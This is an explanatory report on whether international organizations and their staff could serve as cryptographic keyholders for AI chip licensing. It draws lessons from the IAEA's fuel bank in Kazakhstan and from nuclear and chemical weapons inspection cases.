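# International organizations and their staff as keyholders for AI compute

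## What an international keyholder would do

An international keyholder for AI compute would be a person or body outside the company or country that owns a large cluster of AI chips, and the chips could not run without its cryptographic signature. The signature would be a form of compute authorization, which is permission that a large AI workload needs in order to run and that the chips or the data centre enforce. No such keyholder exists. Engineers have published designs for chips that stop without a signed permission, and a few authors have asked who should sign. The evidence on whether governments would interfere with the signer comes from older international organizations, which states have already given the job of guarding dangerous material or judging powerful governments.

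Hardware is of interest because companies train the most capable, or "frontier", AI models on thousands of specialised chips wired together. The amount of computation is counted in arithmetic steps called floating-point operations (FLOP). In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, ten thousand times as many as GPT-2. He thought another ten-thousandfold increase was possible by 2030, using a data centre with tens of millions of chips drawing five gigawatts.

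Few firms can supply such a place. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a supply chain in which one company (ASML) makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, three make the high-bandwidth memory, and one (TSMC) fabricates almost all the advanced logic chips. Belfield notes that the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control lists have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, so by this measure AI chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment. This advantage could fade if better algorithms let developers do the same work with fewer chips. The relevant clusters would then shrink, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that the search for hidden sites would be the first part of a control system to fail. Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 top-end chips, but may miss smaller ones.

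### One approval, step by step

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out the simplest version in detail. His operating licence is a small signed file containing one chip's identity number, a serial number for the licence, and the number of clock cycles the chip may run. Only someone with the private key, a secret number, can produce the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Petrie had national regulators in mind, but the same files would work for an international keyholder.

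A company that wants to train a model on 50,000 chips for three months, for example, would collect the chips' identity numbers and send them to the keyholder through a web portal or even by email. It would include a statement of who owns the chips, where they are and what the run is for.

The keyholder then checks the request against its criteria. Petrie does not specify these, but they might resemble what Belfield suggests for domestic regulators: advance notice of the run, a structured argument that it is acceptably safe, and evidence that thieves could not easily steal the finished model. The keyholder has to rely on documents and what inspectors can confirm, because the chip in Petrie's design only counts cycles and cannot distinguish a dangerous language model from a weather simulation.

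If the request passes, the keyholder signs 50,000 licences, one per chip. Because a single private key could be stolen, Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, or from some fraction of them, such as two thirds.

The company loads the files. Each chip checks that the identity number is its own, that the serial number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is sensible, and that the signature matches the public key stored in its firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls a chip). It then records the serial number in memory that the owner cannot easily rewrite, adds the cycles to a meter, and runs normally.

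A licence expires through use. The meter counts down, and at zero the chip halts and checks for another licence. Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at one to two billion cycles a second would use up in six to twelve days. To stop the training run, a keyholder only has to withhold the next batch of licences and wait for the current ones to run out.

The wait depends on how many used licences a chip can record. Petrie would record them in one-way memory, of which a chip may have only tens or hundreds of bits to spare. If each licence uses up one bit and the chip works for five years, each licence must last about eighteen days with a hundred bits, or three months with twenty, so fewer bits make the wait longer. Owners could also hoard unused licences in case approvals stop, so the keyholder would want signed proof from the chips that the last batch has been used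 before it issues more.

A more ambitious family of designs puts an expiry date on the firmware as well. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called flexHEG, which seals each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor", a second chip through which all data and instructions must pass. The guarantee processor would block the AI chip unless it received new firmware at regular intervals, for example every three months. Signing firmware is a larger power than issuing operating licences, because a licence permits one chip's next stretch of work, while a firmware update can change the rules, such as a limit on the size of training runs, for every chip at once.

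### Dividing the key

A threshold signature, written "k of n", spreads either power over several holders by requiring at least k of the n keyholders to sign before an approval is valid. If three of five keyholders must sign, a thief with two keys cannot produce a valid approval, but a government that controls three can obtain any approval it wants. It also takes three keyholders to block an approval, because their refusal leaves only two willing signers.

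If approval requires k of n keyholders, any k can approve and any n − k + 1 can block. Raising the threshold to four of five makes a forced approval harder, but lets two refusals block approval. The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so no choice of k protects against both dangers at once. Adding keyholders helps only if they are independent of each other.

The damage a refusal does depends on what the chips do by default when the keyholders do not agree. They might stop, continue under the old rules, or fall back to limited use. In *Part III* of the flexHEG series, Aarne and Petrie (2025) start from a configuration in which new rules need every approver's signature but a majority can extend the current ones, so that a failed negotiation does not switch off the world's AI chips. They warn that if an extension needs too few signatures, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly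 extend the old, looser ones for its own data centres. A fallback to limited use would ease the problem by always permitting small clusters and previously approved work, though Aarne and Petrie expect it to be very hard to build in early versions.

### What the chips can enforce in 2026

Some of the necessary components are already in use. Nvidia's documentation for the H100, a widely used AI chip, describes hardware that checks the firmware's signature at start-up and blocks a return to older versions. Based on this documentation, Petrie estimated that a developer could build a proof of concept of offline licensing in three months and a sturdier version in six, but warned that the relevant details of chip architecture are not public.

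*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) is much more cautious. It surveys twenty mechanisms and places on-chip metering of computation among those that still need research and have no working prototype. The H100 contains counters that record its operations, but they were designed for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take eighteen months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years before enough chips carried them. The two assessments conflict less than they seem to, because Petrie describes a lock that would stop a smuggler or an ordinary customer, while Ansari asks what would satisfy rival governments under a treaty. In 2026, only Petrie's weaker standard looks close to being met.

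The chip's manufacturer could also override the weaker lock, Petrie's design, because the regulator's public key sits inside firmware that the manufacturer signs. The manufacturer could issue new firmware with a different public key. For the H100 the manufacturer is Nvidia, an American company, so an international keyholder that relied on this arrangement would keep its position only as long as Nvidia and the US government allowed it. The flexHEG designs avoid this by requiring the approvers' own signatures on new firmware and by placing the approvers' public keys in the guarantee processor during assembly.

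The state that hosts a data centre could also send in soldiers, expel the keyholder's inspectors and keep the chips. The chips would go on working for some days or weeks, until they used up their current licences and any others the owner had stored. In Petrie's design, a chip that shuts down loses the unused part of its current licence, so a power cut would shorten this period. Once the chips halted, the state's engineers would try to get them running again, perhaps by feeding the meter false signals or disabling the circuit that stops the chip. Petrie expects physical attacks to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Those difficulties offer less protection against a government with its own laboratories and several months to work than against criminals.

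The flexHEG proposal addresses this with an enclosure that detects intrusion and wipes the secret keys inside. It could also blow microscopic fuses so that the AI chip never runs again. An enclosure that can withstand a determined state is still a goal. Aarne and Petrie themselves doubt that tamper protection could be fully trusted without inspections, which the seizure would have ended. The number of chips the attacker must open depends on the aim. Training a large new model in breach of the rules would take a great many, but one may be enough to steal a powerful model that was supposed to stay within protected hardware.

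Ansari concludes that the sensible standard is tamper evidence, as in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards, which use accounting and inspections to check whether states divert nuclear material to weapons. An attack would leave traces, and other governments would decide how to respond. On this view, a keyholder's refusal would delay a host state and give other governments warning.

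Aarne and Petrie describe a case worse than seizure, in which one state secretly finds a flaw that unlocks very many devices at once, then refuses to sign the update that would fix it. That state would be free of the old rules while every other state stayed bound by them. They think this possibility alone could make binding rules unacceptable to major powers, and they mildly favour agreements based only on verification, which the other states can abandon as soon as they catch one cheating.

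### Two candidates

Petrie and colleagues observe that a trusted third party could solve the whole problem, but that one acceptable to all major powers is extremely difficult to find or create in the present international system. The sealed device is meant to take that party's place, though somebody still has to sign the rules it enforces.

One candidate is a secretariat, the permanent staff of an international organization under a director-general or secretary-general. Its claim to neutrality is based on law. Article 100 of the United Nations Charter of 1945 says that the Secretary-General and staff may not seek or receive instructions from any government or other outside authority, and that they answer only to the organization. Article VIII(46) of the Chemical Weapons Convention places the same duty on the director-general, inspectors and staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of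 Chemical Weapons, which the treaty created. Employees under such a duty are called international civil servants. Both treaties also oblige member states not to try to influence these people in their work.

The wording of the two articles differs in one way that matters for a keyholder. Chemical weapons staff are responsible only to the Conference and the Executive Council, which both consist of member states. Officials there must ignore instructions from any single government, but they are not independent of the member states acting together, because they serve bodies in which those states vote.

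The other candidate is a panel of states, each holding a key in its own name. This arrangement relies on the members' rivalry rather than their neutrality, since a government that wants to abuse the system needs signatures from others who have reasons to refuse. There is a separate dispute over whether every state must agree or a large majority is enough. Mixed forms are also possible, in which a secretariat checks the requests and states sign them. This would somewhat resemble the IAEA, where inspectors report and a board of member states judges.

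### Who has proposed what

Only two of the main proposals involve keys. In the flexHEG reports, the signers of new rules are "approvers", most likely a handful of major states or blocs, with smaller states perhaps sharing one key. For operating licences, Aarne and Petrie suggest a much looser rule: any one major state from an agreed list could sign, so a chip would stop working only if all of them refused. They would have an international body standardize the design, keep a register of chips and monitor production. The body might also hold a kind of key at the factory, where machines locked to the approved design would need authorization from its representative to make a different one.

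The other proposal with keys is the "pause button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). It combines offline licensing, which requires a signer, with limits on computation built into the chips and a global register of chip locations. Al Ramiah and colleagues would leave control over the largest clusters to "authorized actors or automated mechanisms", which could mean a UN agency or a national ministry.

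Belfield's International AI Agency, the best-known attempt to apply the IAEA model to AI, would hold no keys. It would develop safeguards, monitor whether national regulation meets them and, in a late phase, try out audits and inspections of data centres. Enforcement would come from a separate Secure Chips Agreement, which would bar states without a certified regime from importing advanced chips. This would block future deliveries but would not shut down chips already in a country.

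Inspection is the more common idea in the wider literature. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for international agreements on AI and found on-site inspectors in seven of them, kill-switches in four and offline licensing in three.

Diplomats have not gone even as far as Belfield. On 21 September 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (Office of the President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), an appeal with 22 first signatories, including themselves. It asks UN member states to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A News reported that Støre compared the institution to the IAEA. The appeal does not mention licences or keys. The Hindustan Times pointed out in *World leaders call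 for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) that it is not binding and does not create an agency. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories, and an effective panel of keyholders would need at least the United States and China.

Two months later, at a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* quotes him as asking states to "begin discussions". The next day, he told the Security Council that the work meant common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for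 cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). His proposal covers standards and verification but, again, not keys. Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

### Four ways to defeat a keyholder

A government that dislikes a keyholder's decisions has four options that are easier than breaking the cryptography. Governments have tried versions of all four on existing international organizations.

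A government can obtain a signature by threatening, bribing or arresting a keyholder, or by stealing the key. If k signatures are required, it must do this k times. But if all the keyholders work for one secretariat, one order from the director-general may produce every signature, so a rule requiring three of five signatures could in practice depend on one person.

A party that wants to block a signature needs n − k + 1 refusals or some way to make signing impossible, such as shutting out the inspectors whose findings the keyholder relies on, or cutting officials off from the banks and software companies they depend on. Blocking the signature switches off other people's chips if the default rule is to stop, and keeps an outdated rule in force if the default is to continue.

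It can replace the keyholder while leaving the existing keys and the treaty as they are. A vote can remove the director-general, and a more compliant one can take over. Alternatively, on chips like the H100, a firmware update can install a different public key.

A member state can also weaken the keyholder by withholding its membership fees or recalling the experts it has lent. The keyholder then keeps its legal authority but loses the people who could tell a safe training run from a dangerous one. The remaining staff must either sign requests they have not checked or let the licences expire.

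## The nuclear fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA owns 90 tonnes of uranium in a warehouse at Oskemen, in eastern Kazakhstan. Its Director General can sell this uranium to a country that can no longer obtain reactor fuel by other means. This existing arrangement comes close to an international keyholder, because an official of the secretariat decides whether to release a sensitive good under criteria that governments set in advance.

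The warehouse holds low-enriched uranium (LEU), which is just under 5 per cent U-235, the fissile isotope, compared with 0.7 per cent in natural uranium. LEU fuels most power reactors and is useless for a bomb. But a plant that makes LEU can also enrich uranium to weapons grade, so many governments would like few countries to own one. A country without a plant has to rely on foreign suppliers, who might cut it off for political reasons. An international reserve should ease that worry and weaken one argument for building a plant. Khlopkov, in *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2011), counted twelve proposals for guaranteed supply between May 2006 and October 2007.

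### How the Agency came to own uranium

The money came from outside the IAEA's regular budget. In September 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a private American organization, offered $50 million towards a stockpile that the IAEA would own and manage. The investor Warren Buffett financed the offer, according to NTI's *IAEA Board Agrees to Create International Nuclear Fuel Bank*. Member states had to add $100 million in cash or uranium, and the IAEA had to approve the plan within two years. Vovchok, in the same 2011 volume as Khlopkov, lists pledges of $49.54 million from the United States, up to €25 million from the European Union, $10 million each from Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, and $5 million from Norway.

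Getting the fuel bank approved took longer than raising the money for it. NTI extended its deadline three times before the Board of Governors, the 35 member states that direct the IAEA's work, voted on 3 December 2010. Twenty-eight governments supported the plan, none opposed it, six abstained and Pakistan was absent, according to Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan*. A year earlier, eight governments had voted against a similar Russian reserve at Angarsk, in Siberia. A European diplomat told Horner that the United States had lobbied hard in the meantime and that the Board's membership had become more favourable. The change in membership probably mattered a good deal, because none of the eight opponents voted yes in 2010. Four abstained, three had left the Board, and Pakistan was absent.

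Opponents mainly worried that a fuel guarantee would become a reason to deny them their own enrichment plants. Early versions of the idea had required buyers to give up enrichment. The plan the Board approved rules out that requirement, so a country can buy from the bank while building an enrichment plant.

By December 2010 only Kazakhstan had offered to host the bank. It signed the host agreement on 27 August 2015. Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the IAEA also needed permission to move uranium across its neighbours' territory. The IAEA's Board approved a transit agreement with Russia together with the host agreement, and China signed its own in April 2017, according to World Nuclear News' *Chinese transit assured for LEU Bank*. The storage building opened on 29 August 2017 and stood empty for two years. The first 32 cylinders arrived on 17 October 2019 and the remaining 28 on 10 December, according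 to the IAEA. The uranium in the second shipment was mined in Kazakhstan and enriched in Russia.

### From a request to a delivery

A government that wants uranium from Oskemen has to show that exceptional circumstances have interrupted its supply and that it cannot buy LEU on the market or obtain it in any other way. It must also satisfy three conditions about its nuclear record, which NTI sets out:

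- It has a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, which lets IAEA inspectors check all its peaceful nuclear activities.
- The IAEA has concluded that the country has not diverted any of the nuclear material it declared.
- The Board is not considering any problem with safeguards in that country.

The condition about comprehensive safeguards was added late. An earlier draft without it would have let nuclear-weapon states and countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) buy from the bank (Carnegie Endowment, 2009). The final version excludes India, which still voted for it and said it would like to take part as a supplier.

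If a country qualifies for fuel from either the Oskemen or the Angarsk reserve, the Director General makes the final decision to supply it, according to NTI. Horner reports in *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan* that the Board's resolution on Angarsk states that the Board need not authorize each sale and that the Director General should keep it informed of agreements with buyers. Khlopkov explains that the Board doesn't vote on each sale because some of its members might be the governments that had cut off the buyer's fuel, and they could vote to block the replacement.

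The Board can still influence sales indirectly. Governments that wanted to keep uranium from a country would have no vote on its request, but they could try to keep a safeguards question about that country on the Board's agenda. If they succeeded, the country would fail the third condition. The Director General's discretion is mostly in judging whether the interruption is real and politically caused. The standard at Angarsk is fairly generous to the applicant, who must show prima facie evidence of a disruption, and there must be no clear information to the contrary.

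The buyer pays the market price, and the IAEA uses the money to restock the bank, according to Modern Power Systems. Under the host agreement, printed in the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement between the Government* (2016), Kazakhstan pays for storage, including electricity, heating and local staff. The IAEA pays for the uranium, its transport and the monitoring equipment, plus a storage fee of one euro a year.

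### The Russian reserve at Angarsk

Russia keeps 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride at Angarsk, and the IAEA owns none of it until the moment of sale. The stock is enough for two full loads of a large reactor and was worth about $300 million in early 2011. Under an agreement signed in March 2010, once the Director General notifies the Russian government that a country qualifies, Russia must deliver the requested amount to the IAEA in St Petersburg and issue all the necessary licences in time. Ownership passes to the IAEA at the port and almost immediately to the buyer. The IAEA insisted on this so that it would not be liable for an accident in transit. Before any of this happens, the buyer must promise not to use the uranium for weapons, and not to enrich it further or reprocess the spent fuel without the IAEA's consent.

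Russia bears all the costs until the sale. It used an existing nuclear site, so it had spent only about $1 million on the storage facility by the end of 2010 and filled the reserve about a year after the Board's approval, compared with nine years at Oskemen.

The cheaper Russian arrangement gives the IAEA less control over the uranium. The Director General's notification creates a legal duty, but Russian officials have to carry it out. Russia also sells enriched uranium abroad, so if it cut off a customer for political reasons, the Director General would be asking the same government to replace the supply. The agreement provides only for consultations in a dispute, and either party can end it with a year's notice. At Oskemen, the Director General can transfer ownership without a Russian decision, although the buyer may still need Russia's or China's cooperation to get the cylinders home.

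### The custody powers that went unused

Both reserves are modest compared with the powers that governments wrote into the IAEA's Statute, which came into force in 1957. Article IX allows member states to deposit fissile material with the Agency, which is then responsible for storing and protecting it. Under Article XII.A.5, the Agency can also require a country to deposit material in projects under its safeguards. To prevent stockpiling, this applies to any plutonium or other special fissionable material recovered from the country's reactors beyond what it needs for stated peaceful uses. The Agency would have to return the material promptly if the country requested it for a peaceful use.

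The Agency never put compulsory deposit into practice. The power covered only the Agency's own projects and cases in which states had asked it to apply safeguards, and most countries got their reactors and fuel directly from supplier governments. The safeguards agreements that states later signed under the NPT do not require them to deposit anything.

States were also unwilling to accept such limits. Khlopkov attributes the failure of international fuel schemes from the 1950s to the 1980s chiefly to disagreement over specific terms, and notes that governments were reluctant to give up a national right to parts of the fuel cycle. The same objection arose again in 2007, while Russia and Kazakhstan were founding an international enrichment company at Angarsk. Their draft agreement admitted only countries without enrichment plants. Several governments, including Kazakhstan's own, made clear that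 they would not give up the right to enrich, and the negotiators removed the condition shortly before signing.

At the IAEA's 2010 General Conference, Russia described the Angarsk reserve as the first practical use of one of the Statute's basic provisions, which concerned supply. Governments had accepted that the Agency could sell them uranium, but still not that it could take plutonium away from them.

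The idea of custody came up again in 2026, during talks over Iran's stock of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center Of A Nuclear Deal* reported that Kazakhstan was under discussion as a possible custodian. The Oskemen bank has no legal basis for holding highly enriched uranium, so the transfer would need a separate agreement, a dedicated facility and new funding, according to Al Bayan's *بنك الوقود النووي في كازخستان* ("The nuclear fuel bank in Kazakhstan"). In late May, senior Iranian sources said that Tehran had not agreed to hand over the stock, according to another report in Al Bayan.

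### What the bank implies for AI keys

No country appears to have asked for the uranium at Oskemen. The plant that stores it said in The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* that no country had done so since December 2019. The evidence for 2026 is indirect. *Безопасность, не вызывающая сомнений* ("Safety beyond doubt") (Vologodskaya, January 2026) described 60 cylinders in the store, the full number delivered in 2019.

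The bank shows that governments will agree in advance to let a secretariat release a sensitive good without a vote on each case. It does not show what they would do if a Director General approved a sale that a powerful member opposed. Taking the decision away from the Board protects a buyer from hostile votes, but it also means an angry government has only one official to pressure.

Agreement was also easier because little depended on the bank. It holds one full load for a typical large reactor, and about 440 reactors were operating worldwide in 2011. A refusal would matter to a country with no other supplier, but its reactors would keep running on the fuel already inside them, usually for many months. Other countries would keep buying on the market. An AI keyholder, by contrast, would have to renew short-lived licences continually, so a refusal or even a delay would quickly become expensive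 for the owner of the compute.

The criteria for release would also be harder to write for AI. Low-enriched uranium is a standard product, so the Director General mainly has to judge the buyer, whose record IAEA inspectors have already checked. A keyholder for AI would also have to judge the training run, including what the finished model might be able to do, and there is no inspection system comparable to IAEA safeguards to inform that judgement.

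A keyholder for AI compute would depend on its host state in almost the same way as the IAEA does in Kazakhstan. The IAEA has strong legal rights at Oskemen. Its property is immune from search and confiscation, and Kazakh officials may access the uranium without the Director General's consent only for regulatory inspections, the operator's duties and emergencies. The IAEA can also add its own locks, seals and monitoring equipment. But Kazakh police guard the site, and a Kazakh company runs it under a Kazakh licence. If the government kept the uranium, the IAEA could take the dispute to three arbitrators, who would have no means of getting the cylinders out. A keyholder would be in much the same position if a state seized a data centre, although seized uranium, unlike chips with expiring licences, would remain usable.

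Transit is less of a problem for keys than for nuclear fuel, since keyholders can send signatures electronically, but the inspectors who check the chips would still need visas. Kazakhstan has promised to let IAEA staff in and out for as long as the host agreement lasts. The agreement's first ten-year term ends in January 2027, and it renews automatically unless one side gave notice at least a year before.

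## Inspectors and governors at the nuclear agency

The Director General alone decides whether to release uranium from Oskemen. But in safeguards, the IAEA's main work, governments have kept the decisive judgement. Inspectors gather the facts, the Director General reports them, the Board of Governors decides whether a state has broken its agreement, and the UN Security Council may punish it. Anyone designing an international keyholder would have to divide similar jobs.

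### From an inspector's finding to a sanction

Part of Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute sets out the procedure for handling non-compliance. Inspectors must report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. If the Board agrees that a state has not complied, it calls on the state to remedy this and reports the case to the Security Council, the General Assembly and all IAEA members.

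The process is looser in practice. According to *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (Findlay, 2015), analysts now combine the inspectors' results with satellite images and intelligence from member states, and the head of the safeguards department decides what to take to the Director General. The Director General may then telephone, write or fly to the country's capital before he tells the Board anything. Since 2003 the secretariat has not felt bound to use the word "non-compliance" in its reports. Findlay approves, because leaving the verdict to governments protects the secretariat's reputation for neutrality.

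Governments have never agreed on what "non-compliance" means. Carlson (2022) points out in *IAEA safeguards* that, under the standard safeguards agreement, the Board can act without proof of a bomb if the Agency cannot confirm that no nuclear material has gone into weapons. Carlson thinks the evidence should at least make diversion more likely than not. This vagueness leaves plenty of room for politics. By 2015 the secretariat had reported eight states for violations, and the Board had found six of them in non-compliance. The other two were Egypt and South Korea, an American ally whose scientists had secretly enriched a small amount of uranium.

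The Board's own penalties are mild. It can cut off the Agency's technical assistance to a state, ask it to return equipment, and recommend that the General Conference, where all members vote, suspend it. Suspension requires a two-thirds majority. Only the Security Council can impose binding sanctions or authorize force, and any of its five permanent members can veto either.

No state has a veto on the Board, but countries with large nuclear industries get seats more easily. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology. It also designates the most advanced member from any of eight world regions not represented among the ten. The General Conference elects another 22 members for two-year terms, with quotas for each region. Elected members must normally step down after their term, while designated members can return every year, so the United States,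 Russia and China always have seats.

The governors need a two-thirds majority of those present and voting to approve the budget, but only a simple majority to find a state non-compliant. Abstentions do not count, so fewer than half of the 35 governors can make that finding.

The Board also appoints the Director General, with the General Conference's approval, for four years. Article VII forbids him and his staff to take instructions from outside the Agency, but places him "under the authority of and subject to the control of the Board". Like the staff of the chemical weapons agency, he is independent of individual governments but answers to them collectively.

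Governments also have some influence over who inspects them. The Agency must consult a state before assigning inspectors there, and under the standard agreement the state can object to a particular person, at once or years later. If repeated objections get in the way of inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the Board. A government can use this right to keep out someone it suspects of spying, but also to remove the inspectors who know its facilities best. In June 2024 the Board called on Iran to restore the designation of key inspectors, according to FDD's *IAEA Members Vote to Censure Iran Over Nuclear Violations* (2024).

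### North Korea, 1992 and 1993

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. On 4 May, ahead of schedule, it sent the IAEA a list of its nuclear material and facilities. Inspectors worked in the country from 25 May to 7 June and took samples of the plutonium that North Korea admitted to having.

Chemists can estimate when someone last purified plutonium, because one of its isotopes decays into americium at a known rate. Findlay writes that the samples showed North Korea had extracted plutonium from used reactor fuel at least once before the occasion it had declared. The reported and measured quantities differed by only 60 grams, and the secretariat did not normally treat anything under 100 grams as a discrepancy. Olli Heinonen, one of the inspectors, argued that they should tell the Director General, Hans Blix, anyway because the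 North Koreans had been so evasive. After a debate among the safeguards staff, they told him.

Blix spent the following months trying to give North Korea a way out. When inspectors suspected that two undeclared sites held nuclear waste, which could reveal how much plutonium the country had made, he asked for "visits". He avoided the term "special inspection", which means access to places or information beyond what a state has declared, because no government likes to be threatened with one. North Korea refused the visits and then a formal special inspection.

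On 22 February 1993 Blix took the case to a closed meeting of the Board. The governors saw American satellite images of a trench running from a laboratory to an underground waste tank. The secretariat had never before shown them a member state's intelligence. North Korea's ambassador called the images fake. Brazil, China, India and Russia had misgivings about ordering an inspection, but on 25 February the Board unanimously called for access to both sites. North Korea responded on 12 March by announcing that it would leave the NPT.

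On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance by 28 votes to 2, with 4 abstentions. China and Libya voted against. The finding came less than eleven months after the declaration, which is fast for a process that gives a state many chances to explain itself.

The Security Council was slower to act. It issued a mild statement on 8 April and a resolution on 11 May that only "called upon" North Korea to comply, because China objected to anything stronger. In 1994 the United States negotiated a freeze of the main reactors and put off the question of the two sites. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002. The inspectors had caught the lie within months, but the Council did not impose sanctions until October 2006, more than thirteen years later, after North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon.

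### Iraq, early 2003

The secretariat and the United States were on the same side in the North Korean case, but ten years later they disagreed in public about Iraq.

The usual chain of reporting did not apply in Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave the job of dismantling Iraq's nuclear programme to the Director General personally. Findlay explains that the United States wanted to keep the Board out because Iraq was a member and had friends there. When inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, Blix's successor, Mohamed ElBaradei, therefore reported directly to the Council, and the governors did not vote on his conclusions.

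The American government claimed that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa and tried to buy aluminium tubes for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. President George W. Bush repeated both claims in his State of the Union address on 28 January 2003. In early February the United States gave the Agency copies of letters that seemed to show a sale of uranium by Niger. ElBaradei's staff compared them with genuine correspondence from Niger's government and quickly found that they were forgeries. One letter from 2000 had the signature of a foreign minister who had left office eleven years earlier. ElBaradei asked two colleagues to help him find less sensational words for the finding.

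ElBaradei told the Council on 7 March that the documents were "not authentic". He also said that the evidence suggested the tubes were for rockets, and that in three months inspectors had found no plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. Nine days later, Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that he thought ElBaradei was wrong. The invasion began on 20 March. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, which the United States had set up to search for the weapons, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991.

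The IAEA secretariat contradicted the United States, its most powerful member, on the eve of the Iraq war, and was right. The United States later opposed a third term for Director General Mohamed ElBaradei, but the Board reappointed him in 2005. This is probably the best evidence that international civil servants can withstand pressure from a great power. But ElBaradei's report could not block the invasion, so the United States could ignore it. If American forces had needed his signature to invade, the pressure on him would surely have been much greater.

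### Syria, 2007 to 2026

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building near Deir ez-Zor, in eastern Syria. The following year American officials said that it had been a nuclear reactor, built in secret with North Korean help. Syria cleared the site and never fully answered the IAEA's questions.

The United States urged Yukiya Amano, who had replaced ElBaradei, to demand a special inspection, but according to the Carnegie Endowment he did not. Instead he checked the American photographs against publicly available evidence, and in 2011 he reported that the building was very likely a reactor. On 9 June the Board found Syria in non-compliance by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions, so fewer than half of the governors supported the finding. Findlay shows that support had fallen steadily from the vote on Iraq in 1991 through North Korea and Iran to Syria.

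Some governments abstained partly because the case relied on American intelligence, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Tough Choices Facing the IAEA and the Non-Aligned Movement* (2011). Their worry was reasonable eight years after the Niger letters. Russia and China voted no, so the Security Council would not act either.

The case made little progress until rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Samples inspectors had taken that year at one of three places linked to the bombed building contained many particles of processed natural uranium, according to the Arms Control Association (2025). In June 2025 the new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, promised the Agency unrestricted access. In August 2026 Syrian officials led inspectors to a site the old government had never declared. The Agency found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal in the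 country, most of it in fuel rods, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*.

On 9 September 2026 the Board agreed by consensus to terminate its 2011 finding, as Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Saudi Arabia had proposed. The same day it voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to refer Iran to the Security Council (The Express Tribune, 2026).

The excavations confirmed that the building was a reactor, but its purpose is less certain. In *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe*, Robert Kelley, a former director of IAEA inspections, told Zappei (2026) that there was no evidence of a Syrian weapons programme and that the plutonium may have been meant for North Korea. The secretariat could establish what Syria had built once a friendly government let it excavate, but the Board's finding had had very little effect in the thirteen years before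 that.

### Giving the staff more of the judgement, or less

Governments have drawn the line between facts and judgement differently in two other organizations.

Until 2018, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) could report that someone had used chemical weapons in Syria, but not who. A separate team, run jointly with the UN, named culprits until Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in late 2017. On 27 June 2018, the OPCW's member states voted 82 to 24 to give that task to the secretariat. Its new investigation team reported in April 2020 that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. Russia and Syria denied that the organization had any right to assign blame.

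The OPCW's staff now announce who broke the rules, which the IAEA's secretariat avoids doing. Governments still choose the penalty, and in April 2021 they voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights in the organization. Giving the staff this power and suspending Syria each required only a two-thirds majority, so Russia could not block these decisions as it had blocked action in the Security Council.

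The organization set up under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty gives its staff much less to decide. It runs a worldwide network of stations that pick up seismic waves, sound waves and traces of radioactive material, and it sends the data and its own analysis to all member states. Under the treaty, each state makes the final judgement on whether an event was a nuclear explosion. Findlay notes that the network detected North Korea's test in 2006, but nobody could bring a formal case because the treaty was not in force and North Korea had not signed it.

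Under this arrangement, a government would gain little by bullying the staff into silence, since other countries' scientists would have the same recordings. A keyholder could copy part of the arrangement by sending every government the data from each inspected data centre. But governments can disagree for years about whether a tremor was a bomb, while a keyholder must decide whether to renew a chip's licence before it expires.

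### Does the record count against an "IAEA for AI"?

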